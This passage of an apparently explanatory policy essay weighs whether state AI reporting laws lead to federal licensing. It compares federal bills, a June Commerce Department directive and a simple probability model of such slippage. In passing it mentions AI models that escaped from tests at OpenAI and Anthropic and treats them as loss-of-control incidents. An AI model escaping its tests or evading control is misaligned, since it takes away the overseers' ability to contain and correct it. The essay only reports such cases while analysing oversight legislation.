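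But cooperation did not cause the June directive in any obvious way. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and the Commerce Department intervened only after Amazon's researchers found a weakness. The department could have sent its letter even if CAISI had never existed, though it might have found it harder to decide when to withdraw the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers judged both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, testing may have shortened the restriction as well as making official approval more feasible.

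This evidence gives someone worried about a slide into licensing more reason to watch voluntary testing than reporting. Blocking SB 53 would have left the testing agreements in place. Ending those agreements would have removed one route to de facto licensing, but the government would also have lost the people best able to tell it that a restriction was unnecessary.

### The federal bills

Congress has begun to consider laws that would give officials power over AI releases. In early December, three main proposals were under discussion, along with a separate bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). None had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals.

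| Bill | What it has in common with the reporting laws | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Computing threshold, definition of catastrophic risk, safety frameworks, incident categories and audits | Officials license the assessors |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Outside verification, as in the audit laws | Officials can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
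| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Its main new rules have no counterpart in the state laws | Models must meet government standards, and officials can block their release |
| MONITOR Act | Outside verification, as in the audit laws | Developers need approval before release |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Its central rule has no counterpart in the state laws | A ban on superintelligence |

The state laws influenced the FRONTIER Act the most. The Act grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would also have limited state law, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

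The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's computing threshold, its measure of catastrophe and its duty to publish and follow a safety framework. It defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, because a loss of control counts even if nobody gets hurt. That definition would probably have covered OpenAI's escaped models, which California considered outside SB 53.

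Under the bill, a developer counts as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This would cover a company that spends heavily before it has many customers, which California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year could miss. Officials may raise the bill's dollar amounts or the computing threshold by regulation, but the clause doesn't let them lower either. They could therefore use it to exempt companies but not to bring more under the law, which prevents one form of mission creep.

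The July bill goes beyond reporting for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Independent organisations would assess whether such a company had reduced its catastrophic risks enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh them. The Commerce Department would license these organisations and would have to revoke a licence if models they had verified fell short, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give assessors a strong reason not to approve a doubtful model. If Congress later made an assessor's approval a condition of release, the result would be a licensing system in which assessors decided which models could be released.

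Trahan's revised version keeps independent organisations and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals. Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of the revision. A critic could cite the revision as the best federal example of a reporting template becoming something stricter, but legislators also had new reasons to ask for stronger powers, because between July and December the public learned about models that had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

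The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could still block the release of a model that met the standards if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities, or require a set level of human oversight, which might amount to banning fully automated AI research. The power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills.

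Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, its closest precedent is the informal approval of mid-2026, and the changed baseline is federal practice on releases. The idea of requiring approval could have come from the GPT-5.6 episode even if no state had ever required a safety framework.

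*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their superintelligence ban in September. A ban is stricter than licensing because a developer cannot satisfy it by passing a test. If legislators took the ban seriously, a bill like MONITOR could become the middle option.

New legislation could also reduce the government's power. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. A developer that has experienced an unpredictable licence requirement may prefer a statute that tells officials what they cannot do. That would be slippage in the opposite direction, from informal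 permission to a law that protects companies from having to seek it.

All three main bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a federal licence could coexist with the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois without either having caused the other. A better test of causation would be whether any legislator who voted to require approval before release cited a state filing, or came to support approval because the companies were already submitting reports.

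### How much slippage remains

A second route to licensing affects the estimate of slippage. Let *s* be the chance that a security scare leads to licensing without any help from a reporting law. Let *r* be the chance that a reporting law leads to licensing when a scare has not already done so. The chance of licensing without a reporting law, *q*, is then *s*, and the chance with one, *p*, is *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*. The slippage probability is the difference:

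*p* − *q* = (1 − *s*) × *r*.

Suppose *r* is 10%. If the chance of licensing through a scare is 5%, the reporting law adds 9.5 percentage points to the chance of licensing. If it is 40%, the law adds 6 points, and if it is 60%, only 4. In the earlier example, where licensing was 20 times as bad as the reporting law was good, the voter broke even if the law added 5 points. That voter would oppose the law under the first two estimates but support it under the third, even though licensing is most likely in that case, because the law adds less to the chance of it.

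This calculation assumes that a reporting law does not affect the scare route. The law would add more than calculated if an alarming incident report caused a scare. It would add less if regular reports helped officials judge which warnings are serious, or reassured legislators that someone is watching. The events of June do not show which effect is larger, because the alarming information reached the government in another way.

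The federal case is also better evidence about the executive branch than about legislatures. A president can act within days under an old national-security law, while a state legislature that wants licensing has to pass a bill. California's reporting law might still make such a bill more likely, even if it had no effect on the Commerce Department. The federal case shows that licensing can arise without any visible help from reporting duties, so observers should not attribute the whole sequence to those duties, but it cannot show that *r* is zero.

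### Clauses that promise no licensing

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department required a licence for two new AI models. The order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for such models, which might reassure someone who wants reporting without licensing.

The Center for American Progress calls the department's action a stark contradiction of the order. The action contradicted the impression the order gave, but probably not its wording. The clause stops officials from treating one section of the order as a source of licensing power, but not from using another source. A later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which included the power to control exports. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have sued the government for breaking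 the promise.

A similar clause in a state reporting law would be even weaker against federal action, since a state cannot limit the Commerce Department's powers. It would be more useful against the state's own officials. In New York, for instance, a developer could cite the clause if the office kept asking for more information, though officials might still find authority in another statute.

Volokh's suggestion that such promises carry moral or political weight is still plausible. The June clause gave critics a text to quote, and the White House has continued to describe its framework as voluntary. The clause did not prevent the export controls, but it may have made a permanent, openly compulsory system harder for the administration to defend.

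To give developers firmer protection, Congress would have to bar officials from requiring approval under any federal law, and decide whether to make an exception for export controls. A broad exception would still allow a letter like the one in June, while a narrow one might stop the government from keeping a dangerous model away from a hostile state. The clause would also have to cover informal requests, because OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without receiving any licence requirement and a ban on those alone would not have helped it. Congress could require officials to publish their requests and let companies challenge them in court, as the Center for American Progress proposes for restrictions on AI models. A company that feared export controls might still choose to comply.
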